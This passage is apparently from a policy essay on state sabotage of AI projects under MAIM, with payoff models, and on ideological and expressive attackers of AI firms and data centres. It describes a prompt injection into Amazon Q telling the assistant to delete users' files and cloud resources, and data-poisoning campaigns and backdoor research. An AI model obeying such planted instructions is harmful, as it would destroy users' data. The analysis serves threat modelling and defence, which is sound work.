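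Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a policy, but their paper also claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that it "will become the default regime". If MAIM already exists, governments can only make it more or less stable, whereas creating it would require them to make threats that they aren't making now.

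Similar premises can support a different policy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race to build it would be self-defeating, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

### When a rival would act on the threat

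A simple model helps to sort out the disagreements. A rival state sabotages a project if

s·b·L > K

where s is the chance that sabotage works, b is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the project would bring dominance, L is the loss the rival fears in that case, and K is what sabotage costs it, including any retaliation. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose b·L. If it attacks, it pays K and still faces the danger when the attack fails, so it expects to lose K + (1 − s)·b·L. The attack is the better choice when the first figure is larger than the second, which gives the rule above.

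Suppose L is 100, K is 20 and s is 0.5. The rival then acts when b exceeds 0.4. If s is only 0.2, the rival never acts, because even complete certainty about the project (b = 1) would raise bsL only to 20, which does not exceed K. The other government can do the same calculation, so the threat does not deter it.

The rungs of the ladder differ in both s and K. The figures below are invented, with L still at 100.

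| Kind of sabotage | s | K | Better than doing nothing if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Missile strike | 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 |

A rival that chose the best option each time would start tampering once b passed 0.2 and switch to an open cyberattack at about 0.53. It would never choose missiles, because the cyberattack leaves it better off at a third of the cost. If it feared a loss of 200 instead of 100, it would prefer missiles once b passed about 0.67.

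The risk that a state will lose control of its AI makes attacks by rivals more likely. For example, a rival that sees a 0.3 chance of American dominance would not launch a cyberattack for that reason alone. If it also sees a separate 0.2 chance that the Americans will lose control of the system, and fears that just as much, the combined chance of 0.5 is enough for it to attack.

### Seeing what a rival is building

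In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may struggle to judge a rival's progress in AI. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to see, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less hardware than its American competitors, and senior US officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying adds another problem, because an agent sent to watch a rival's research can also steal it.

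Arnold expects both false alarms and missed threats. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design and respond too late.

Suppose one large project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 80 percent of the real bids but also 20 percent of the harmless projects. A flagged project then has about a 31 percent chance of being a real bid (0.08 ÷ 0.26), which is too low to justify a cyberattack. If the agency halves its false alarms, the chance rises to 47 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.17) and the state attacks, though more than half of its targets would be harmless. In this example, better intelligence makes the threat credible but also causes mistaken attacks that would not have happened before.

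Higher stakes make this worse. If L were 1,000, the cyberattack would be worthwhile once b passed 0.04, so the state would attack a project it thought was 95 percent likely to be harmless. If proponents of MAIM convince a government that superintelligence would be more catastrophic, that government will need less evidence before it attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but the policy adds to the risk because a government that has promised to attack on suspicion has less room to wait for better evidence.

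Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what the chips in a data centre are being used for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

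### Red lines and time

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis objects that MAIM has no usable red line, a clear limit beyond which an attack would follow. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even a model meant for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research.

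He also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

The chance that sabotage succeeds, s, depends partly on timing. If a cyberattack works half the time when it comes early enough, and the rival has only an even chance of spotting the project early enough, s falls to 0.25. The rival then has to be more than 80 percent sure before it acts, and it may not be that sure until it is too late.

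Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. If talks fail, states can show where the limit is through small initial acts of sabotage.

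The power grid is weak evidence that vague limits deter, since nobody knows how many states wanted to attack it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a better example. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a member state shot it down, yet Russia would probably intrude more if it knew that nobody would respond. But both sides can see a jet cross a border, while a gradual rise in the share of research done by machines may not be visible to either government.

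Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. States would then have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that s is high enough. They wrote the article at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, before Delaney's essay. They argue that a cyberattack may leave much of a project intact, and that the victim can rebuild a ruined data centre, move training to another site, spread it over several, or put it underground.

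Abecassis points out that developers watch training closely and can restore a version of the model saved before any sabotage. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

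Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block such an attack altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against sabotage would take considerable time and effort and divert resources from research, so the threat slows a rival even if nobody carries it out. That seems right, but delay may not be enough to make a state give up. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its own project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged.

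Their point concerns the state under threat, which must decide whether to continue its project. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to it and the project costs 10. If sabotage works half the time, going ahead still yields 40 on average (0.5 × 100 − 10), while giving up yields nothing. Giving up would be the better choice only if sabotage worked more than 90% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the rival would have to add a punishment that inflicted a loss of more than 40. Abecassis expects MAIM to move towards such punishment, shifting from sabotaging AI projects to threatening other targets, which would be far more dangerous. He acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up even when going ahead has the higher average payoff.

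Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this, though they could make more of it. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, rather than to AI development as such. A state that complied would keep its laboratories, its customers and a slower route to better models. If that were worth 45, complying would be better than a gamble worth 40, even though sabotage works only half the time. MAIM is therefore more likely to change how states develop AI than to make them stop.

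### What the saboteur risks

A government that attacks another great power's data centres risks retaliation, and K is the harm it expects to suffer as a result. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In the example, an open cyberattack is never worth more than 50 to the rival, so the rival has no reason to launch one if K is 50 or more. The United States could also raise K by promising severe retaliation.

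Much of the argument depends on comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff it is named after. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, good warning of an attack, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether everyone would keep control of their weapons.

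Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's commentary, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

A formal model shows one way in which the two situations differ. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

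(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. With π at 0.1, I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. Doubling D raises that to 18,100, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In a race to build human-level AI, D drops out. A player who holds back does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because the other player may go ahead anyway.

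The model covers the decision to deploy an AI system, not the decision to sabotage one. It gives proponents of MAIM some support, because it suggests fear of a shared disaster won't slow a race without an additional threat. But it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics apply the wrong standard to MAIM, which relies on preemption rather than retaliation. In their view, a state therefore doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. Sabotage also works without attribution, because the project fails regardless of who wrecked it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state seeking total power.

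The reply deals well with attribution as a condition for denial, and a saboteur who stays hidden even lowers his own K. But hidden sabotage could also be blamed on the wrong state. Russia has a weaker AI industry and so more reason to sabotage other countries' projects. It might damage an American project and let the United States blame China.

Iran is a poor model for the other states. It had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and five months after Hendrycks and Khoja drew the comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with it. Calling sabotage self-defence does not help much either, because K depends on how the victim sees the attack, and a government that thinks of its data centres as ordinary industry will see an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. That may happen, but the first state to attempt sabotage would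 have to act before it knew whether attitudes had changed.

### Hardening and reassurance

MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and have good means of disrupting them. Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who prefers the race should want them to fortify their data centres in advance.

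Partial hardening could be worse than either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The invented figures in the table show why. Suppose better security cuts the success rate of an open cyberattack from 0.5 to 0.1 and makes covert tampering useless. A rival with b at 0.6, which would previously have launched the cyberattack, now does nothing, as the operator wanted, but a rival with b at 0.8 now fires missiles.

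A developer should still secure its networks, because the weaknesses that would let a rival government into a training run would also let in thieves and criminals. But a developer with strong digital security should expect more physical attacks from states that badly want to stop it, so its threat model should consider digital and physical defence together.

Several researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep pace in AI, and disperse and protect their infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also make resilience the main way to prevent a war over AI. These plans lower s and, by preserving the means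 to retaliate, raise K. Mazarr's plan also relies on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no government faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong and b jumps within a few months, the promise not to attack may not last.

A leading state can also try to lower b directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI allowed it to. The paper points out that an adversary may doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it this way. Suppose a Chinese analyst gives these three claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each assuming the previous ones are true. Multiplied together, they give b of about 0.5. American promises could then prevent the cyberattack without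 being completely convincing. If they reduced the last figure only to 0.6, b would fall to about 0.34, below the 0.4 at which the attack becomes worthwhile.

Such assurances would still be hard to believe. A penalty that seems heavy today may mean little to a state that has since become overwhelmingly powerful, and leaders change. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest discuss, among other options, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any American assurance would comfort Russia. Promises about intentions also don't address the fear that the Americans will lose control of their own system, and reducing that fear takes technical evidence.

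### How much of MAIM already exists

Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three parts. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he treats them as largely independent. The calculation is still useful, because someone who finds each step fairly likely might not notice that all three together are unlikely.

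In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that the American or Chinese government was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. A state that doesn't expect a decisive moment has a low b, so it has no reason to threaten anyone.

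The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia are the closest thing to a test of the model, but they test only part of it. They show that drones can reach large data centres and disable them, possibly for months, but not that a state could halt a leading AI programme this way. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf soon resumed work elsewhere, and Yandex was far behind the leading developers before Ukraine hit it. If a strike reaches its target 90 percent of the time but halts the programme in only a quarter of those cases, the probability that it halts the programme, s, is only about 0.23.

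None of the strikes tested a threat meant to halt a bid for dominance, either. Nobody had threatened to attack Amazon or Yandex unless they stopped a particular line of research, so neither company could have avoided a strike by complying. Iran later threatened American data centres over the war, not over the development of superintelligence.

The attackers were also already at war, or at least retaliating in one, which lowers K because a state already under fire has less to fear from retaliation. If that cut K in the example from 20 to 5, the cyberattack would be worth launching once b passed 0.1 instead of 0.4. Delaney makes a similar point about Taiwan, where fighting between the United States and China would make attacks on American AI infrastructure seem much less outlandish. Operators in either country are therefore probably most likely to face sabotage meant to slow AI down during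 a war that started over something else, when suspicions too weak to justify an attack in peacetime might be enough.

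## Recognising ideological, expressive and irrational attackers

The payoff rule for instrumental attackers (pV − C − qF > A) leaves out what expressive attackers gain from the act itself, such as living up to a cause, impressing their friends or making a speech in court.

The word "irrational" covers several different conditions, and most of them leave some room for deterrence, although defenders often call such attackers irrational and assume that nothing will deter them.

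### What "irrational" can mean

In *Terrorism* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes three things people may mean when they call terrorists irrational: they don't respond to incentives, they aren't narrowly selfish, or their beliefs are systematically wrong.

A person who doesn't respond to incentives would attack whatever the odds or the penalty. An unselfish person may respond strongly to incentives, though perhaps not to threats against himself. For example, someone who would accept prison for his cause might still hold back if he thought an attack would discredit it. A person with false beliefs responds to the incentives he thinks he faces. In the spring of 2020, people who blamed 5G phone masts for COVID-19 destroyed about 90 masts in the United Kingdom. Their belief was false, but burning masts makes sense to someone who holds it.

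Caplan thinks the typical terrorist sympathiser differs only slightly from the selfish, well-informed person of economic theory. Active terrorists arguably depart from both selfishness and accurate beliefs, and suicidal ones probably do. Neither departure makes a person indifferent to consequences, so a defender can still use the payoff rule, as long as it is based on the attacker's values and beliefs instead of the defender's.

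This matters for people who believe that advanced AI will kill everyone. Suppose such a person values preventing this at a million, on a scale where his own imprisonment counts as a loss of 50. If he thinks that killing one executive has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing it, the attack seems to him to be worth 100, twice what he expects to lose. He is led to violence because he overestimates that chance. The company would replace the executive, its competitors would carry on, and the killing could turn the public against everyone who shares his fear. He may be right or wrong about the danger, but many people who share his estimate of it have never attacked anyone.

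### Strategy or belonging

Political scientists disagree about what terrorists want. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Robert Pape examined 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 and found that 179 of them belonged to organised campaigns. Most campaigns aimed to make a democracy withdraw its forces from territory that the attackers considered their homeland. Significant concessions followed about half of the completed campaigns. Pape concluded that the organisations behind them use violence because they have learned that it wins concessions.

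Max Abrahms argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that terrorist groups often don't behave strategically. They rarely achieve their stated aims, yet they reject compromises, change their demands and carry on after getting what they asked for. He argued that people join mainly for close ties with other members. If so, a group can hold together without achieving its stated aims, and achieving them might even break it up.

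If Pape is right that the value of an attack lies mostly in its success, making it fail should discourage the next one. Failure should discourage attackers less if, as Abrahms argues, much of the value lies in taking part, because a failed attack provides that almost as well as a successful one. Both may be right about the same group, since Pape explains what organisations choose and Abrahms explains why individuals join. For example, a leader can order an attack for strategic reasons and send a recruit who joined out of loneliness.

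Neither Pape's account nor Abrahms's fits attacks on AI very well. The campaigns Pape studied made demands that a government could grant, such as withdrawing troops, but no government could grant an anarchist's demand to end industrial civilisation. Abrahms's account suits small, long-lived cells better than it suits a man who travels to another state and attacks alone, unless he hopes the attack will win him companions.

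### Adding the value of the act

An extended payoff can include both kinds of motive:

pG + E − C − q(F − M)

Here G is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds (the V of the earlier rule), E is the value to him of acting at all, and M is the value to him of being punished in public. As before, p is the chance of success, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and punished, and F the penalty. He attacks if the total exceeds the value of his best alternative, which might be lawful protest.

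Suppose p is 0.3, G is 10, E is 8, C is 2, q is 0.9, F is 5 and M is 7. The attack is then worth 3 + 8 − 2 + 1.8 = 10.8 to the attacker. The table compares this attacker with an instrumental one who values success at 35 but gains nothing from the act itself or from being punished. The other numbers are the same for both.

| Change | Expressive attacker | Instrumental attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 4 |
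| Chance of success halved to 0.15 | 9.3 | −1.25 |
| Penalty doubled to 10 | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| Chance of capture halved to 0.45 | 9.9 | 6.25 |

Better locks or a longer prison sentence would deter an instrumental attacker, but neither would make the attack worthless to an expressive one. The expressive attacker wants to be caught because he gains more from capture than he loses from the punishment. A higher chance of capture therefore makes the attack more attractive to him, though it makes the attack less attractive to an instrumental attacker.

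The penalty F would have to exceed 17, more than three times its original level, for the expressive attacker to do better by not attacking. This assumes M stays at 7, but a harsher sentence may raise M by bringing a longer trial and more sympathy. If M rises as fast as F, the extra severity has no effect.

M depends on an audience. *Terrorism as theater* (Cowen, 2006) compares terrorism to television and the stage, as a spectacle for viewers who often live far from the violence. Memorable stories help to raise money and motivate later attackers. In December 2024, a week after the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was shot dead, an Emerson College poll found that 41 percent of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. An attacker who saw that figure might expect to be treated as a hero. He could easily be wrong, but the M that influences his decision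 is the approval he expects.

Nobody can measure E or M directly, so a defender has to infer them from behaviour. Someone who hides his identity and never claims the attack probably cares about its effect. A group that publishes a statement but hides its members' identities wants attention without prison, so its E is high and its M is below F. Someone who films himself or waits for the police may want the trial.

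### What the record shows

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and ran away. It briefly set a security gate alight, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured in either incident.

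Officials say the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home had written a document that threatened Altman and other AI executives and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that he allegedly wrote that because he was urging others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". State prosecutors filed eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*. The charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty on 5 May and also faces federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing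 for 19 August.

If the allegations are true, his conduct is mixed evidence of whether he wanted to avoid capture. Running away from the house suggests that he did, but threatening security guards at a staffed office made arrest very likely. The line about sincerity suggests a high E. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a brief from an American security research group, says that his online posts moved from an interest in AI safety to endorsing martyrdom for the cause, which would suggest a high M. But the brief calls him the "perpetrator" although he has pleaded not guilty, and a person's posts are weak evidence of how he would feel in prison.

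Four days before the San Francisco attack, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had recently supported a proposed data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note suggests a motive but doesn't identify its writer. Ideology shapes what an attacker wants, but an ideological attacker may want either a result or the act itself. Someone who shoots at a councillor's house to change how the council votes wants a result, which makes him an instrumental attacker.

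In Europe, small anarchist cells have carried out most of the recent attacks. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack in November 2025 on the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris. The cell that claimed the attack accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying it works with makers of AI weapons used in Gaza. In January 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed it as a blow against the fossil fuel industry and energy-intensive data centres.

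The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, by Lubrano's count. The most prominent, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. The network claims its attacks, but its members try to stay anonymous, so a higher chance of arrest should deter them more than it would deter someone who wants a trial. They also choose targets whose loss does practical damage, which suggests that they want results as well as publicity.

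Lubrano sees two strategies in anti-technology violence. Attackers target researchers and executives to inspire others to do the same, and they target infrastructure to speed up the collapse of the technological system. He expects frequent sabotage and some escalation. The incidents he lists are consistent with this forecast, but a list of recent attacks can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. He acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive database, because existing ones classify many such attacks under broader headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing".

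Some incidents that look relevant may not belong in such a database. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, someone allegedly fired a shot towards the same property, and San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge. Unless evidence of a political motive emerges, counting the incident as an extremist attack would make the trend look worse than it is.

### Grievances and the search for someone to blame

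In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Lubrano divides the grievances behind anti-technology extremism into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern what technology does to people's sense of meaning, identity and control over their lives. Existential grievances come from seeing technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation.

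The grievance in the document attributed to Moreno-Gama is existential, and so is much of the Vulkangruppe's talk of protecting the Earth. The Equinix attackers' complaint is harder to classify, because they objected mainly to how governments use AI. The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose work The Soufan Center summarises, sorts AI grievances into those about the economy, the power of states and institutions, and people's personal and social lives. Complaints like the Equinix attackers' belong in the second category.

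Veilleux-Lepage's main addition is the "accountability gap". Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses someone's claim for benefits. Its designers made their choices months earlier and had never heard of the claimant, and the official who sends the letter didn't make the decision. The claimant has been harmed but can't find anyone who decided to harm him. Veilleux-Lepage argues that the resulting anger may turn towards whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself.

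His framework is theoretical. It draws on historical comparisons and a few early cases, and he doesn't test it on a representative set of attacks or claim to predict when they will happen. He raises the objection that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances but only a handful have allegedly acted on them, and answers that grievances are necessary for this violence but not sufficient.

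That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the accountability gap hard to test, because the theory can explain an attack on a building by the lack of a person to blame and an attack on a chief executive by his visibility. The Equinix attackers also chose a company because of specific business dealings they believed it had, so they apparently had no trouble deciding who was responsible. The gap may better explain some people's anger at AI in general than an attacker's choice of a particular target.

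### Attackers who want to prove a point

Veilleux-Lepage also describes a "demonstrative attacker", who wants to force better regulation by showing that AI infrastructure is poorly protected. He bases this type on Greenpeace, whose activists crashed a drone shaped like Superman into a building at a French nuclear plant in July 2018. Within days, a parliamentary inquiry noted the security failings. A demonstrative attacker targeting AI might get into a data centre, do little or no damage and publish a video of the intrusion.

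An attacker who breaks in to show that security is weak resembles an expressive attacker because he wants publicity, but his aim is instrumental. He needs to get in, since a failed attempt would show that the security works. Better security therefore reduces his chance of success and makes his argument less true. He also has reason to avoid hurting anyone, because casualties would draw attention away from the security failure.

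In the closest AI case so far, in July 2025, a hacker got a malicious instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, through its public code repository. The instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version before noticing, but said that it had not affected any customer's resources. The hacker told 404 Media that he had made the instruction defective on purpose, to expose Amazon's weak security. This may be true, though a saboteur whose code had failed by accident could say the same. A developer who finds a harmless intrusion should therefore treat the stated motive as unproven and examine what the code would have done if it had worked.

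### Workers and researchers on the inside

Employees could also act on these grievances, and Veilleux-Lepage describes two types. One is a worker who has lost income or status to automation, or expects to. The other is an AI researcher who has come to believe that he is helping to build something catastrophic and that nobody in authority will stop it.

His example of the worker is a fire in April 2026 that caused an estimated $500 million in damage at a warehouse in Ontario, California. Federal prosecutors allege that an employee started it, filmed himself doing so and complained about his pay to his Instagram followers. The employee allegedly compared his act to the killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive and predicted that many people would understand, but he didn't mention AI. The case shows how much damage an aggrieved insider might do, but it is little evidence of how many workers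 blame AI for their troubles.

No researcher of the second type is known to have committed or planned violence. Several have resigned and publicly criticised their employers. Veilleux-Lepage argues that a researcher might choose sabotage over leaking if he thought the harm was irreversible and publicity would come too late to change anything. This is plausible, but such a researcher could also turn to colleagues, journalists and legislators, and resigning in public may do more for his cause than damaging a training run his employer can restart.

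The insiders known to have damaged AI work had private motives. The ByteDance intern Tian Keyu wanted computing power, and a Beijing engineer deleted 89 terabytes of data to make room for an acquaintance's model. A threat model limited to ideological employees would have excluded both. Threat models should include private motives until there is evidence that ideological ones are more common.

### Poisoning as protest

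People who object to AI can also try to damage models without touching anyone's computers. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists make small changes to their own images so that a model trained on enough of them learns the wrong associations. Its makers want to raise the cost of training on artists' work without permission. Artists who use it are defending their property, and it is in effect a deterrent, because developers can avoid the damage by not training on those artists' images.

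Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, is more hostile. It asks website operators to direct AI companies' web crawlers to text and code containing deliberate errors. Its anonymous organisers say they see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, and claim that some of them work in the AI industry. Their aim is non-violent sabotage, and a developer can't avoid being targeted by respecting copyright.

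Anyone who contributes to such a project spends very little and probably doesn't expect to be punished. If his costs and penalty are close to zero, a small E is enough to make contributing worthwhile, even if he thinks his pages have almost no chance of harming a leading model. People sign petitions they expect to fail for the same reason. A developer that filters out most of the poisoned pages will protect its model, but it shouldn't expect contributors to lose interest.

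The poison may not work. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents, but that number is a poor guide here because their documents all contained the same trigger, whereas code with scattered errors is mixed in with far more correct code. The organisers may also be wrong about how much of their text gets through the developers' filters. For now, the reasons to take Poison Fountain seriously are the number of people who might join it and the unproven claim that insiders are helping.

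### Strange aims and unsound minds

An attacker with a strange aim can still be careful, patient and responsive to threats. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society. Over 17 years, his 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. He still responded to incentives, since he hid and avoided capture throughout those years, and in 1995 he offered to stop his attacks on people if newspapers published his manifesto.

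A prison psychiatrist diagnosed Kaczynski with paranoid schizophrenia but found him fit to stand trial. He fought his own lawyers' attempts to present him as mentally ill and eventually pleaded guilty. He apparently cared deeply about whether the public would take his ideas seriously. Anyone who dismissed him as mad would have missed this and underestimated how long he could keep up his attacks.

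An attacker with a political manifesto may also be mentally ill. In the San Francisco case, KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held as defense* reports that the district attorney calls the incident a "targeted attack on Mr. Altman", while the defence says that an acute mental health crisis drove it. The defence lawyer has since said that the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial, but that his lawyers weren't pursuing it at the time.

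Planning doesn't rule out psychosis. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had checked in to a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack. Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned to request a late checkout for him, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a plot. He could have been ill even if somebody did help him, and if he was, he may still have understood that guards would try to stop him.

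A defender needs to work out what someone in a similar state to this attacker would notice and react to, and can leave the court to decide how far illness reduces his responsibility. Such a person might be unable to weigh a 19-year sentence against a life sentence, yet still turn back at a locked gate. The defender should record evidence of what an attacker responded to, such as whether he avoided guards, changed his plans or tried to escape, and leave the diagnosis to doctors.

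### Telling critics from attackers

Most people who fear AI, or oppose a data centre near their homes, will never attack anyone. Altman wrote after the attack that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist. The Soufan Center cites a count of hundreds of local groups in 42 American states that were opposing data centres by the end of 2025. It also found that only a small, though growing, number of the anti-AI comments it surveyed were violent.

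Organisations that warn about the dangers of AI condemned the San Francisco attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, also condemned the violence and said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though PauseAI said one had been "ambiguous".

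In November 2025 Stop AI, whose members have blockaded AI companies' offices, announced that it had expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It disavowed his actions and said it had warned the police that he might endanger AI company employees. The companies' critics knew about the possible danger before the companies did, and a developer that treated the whole group as hostile would have been less likely to hear from them.

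Opinions are also a poor warning sign because very few of the people who hold them would attack anyone. Suppose that a country has a million outspoken critics of AI, ten of whom would attack somebody. A screening program that flags nine of the ten, along with 1 percent of the others, would produce about 10,000 names. Fewer than one in a thousand would belong to a real attacker. Investigators would spend nearly all their time on innocent people and would still miss one of the ten.

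Lubrano adds that even radical opponents may be peaceful, since some people who want to dismantle modern technology pursue that goal legally. The strength of a person's views is therefore a poor test of whether they are a threat, and their conduct is a better one. According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama had collected the names and addresses of AI executives, written that others should kill them and travelled to the city where one of them lived. Very few critics of AI do any of these things, and defenders who look for such conduct can ignore the opinions of other critics.

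## Defending against attackers whom threats do not move

Some attackers expect prison and go ahead anyway. The US government declared in its 2002 National Security Strategy that traditional concepts of deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) disagree in *Deterring Terrorism*, arguing that even a group whose members are willing to die depends on less committed helpers and has political goals it would hate to see fail.

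### What a committed attacker can still lose

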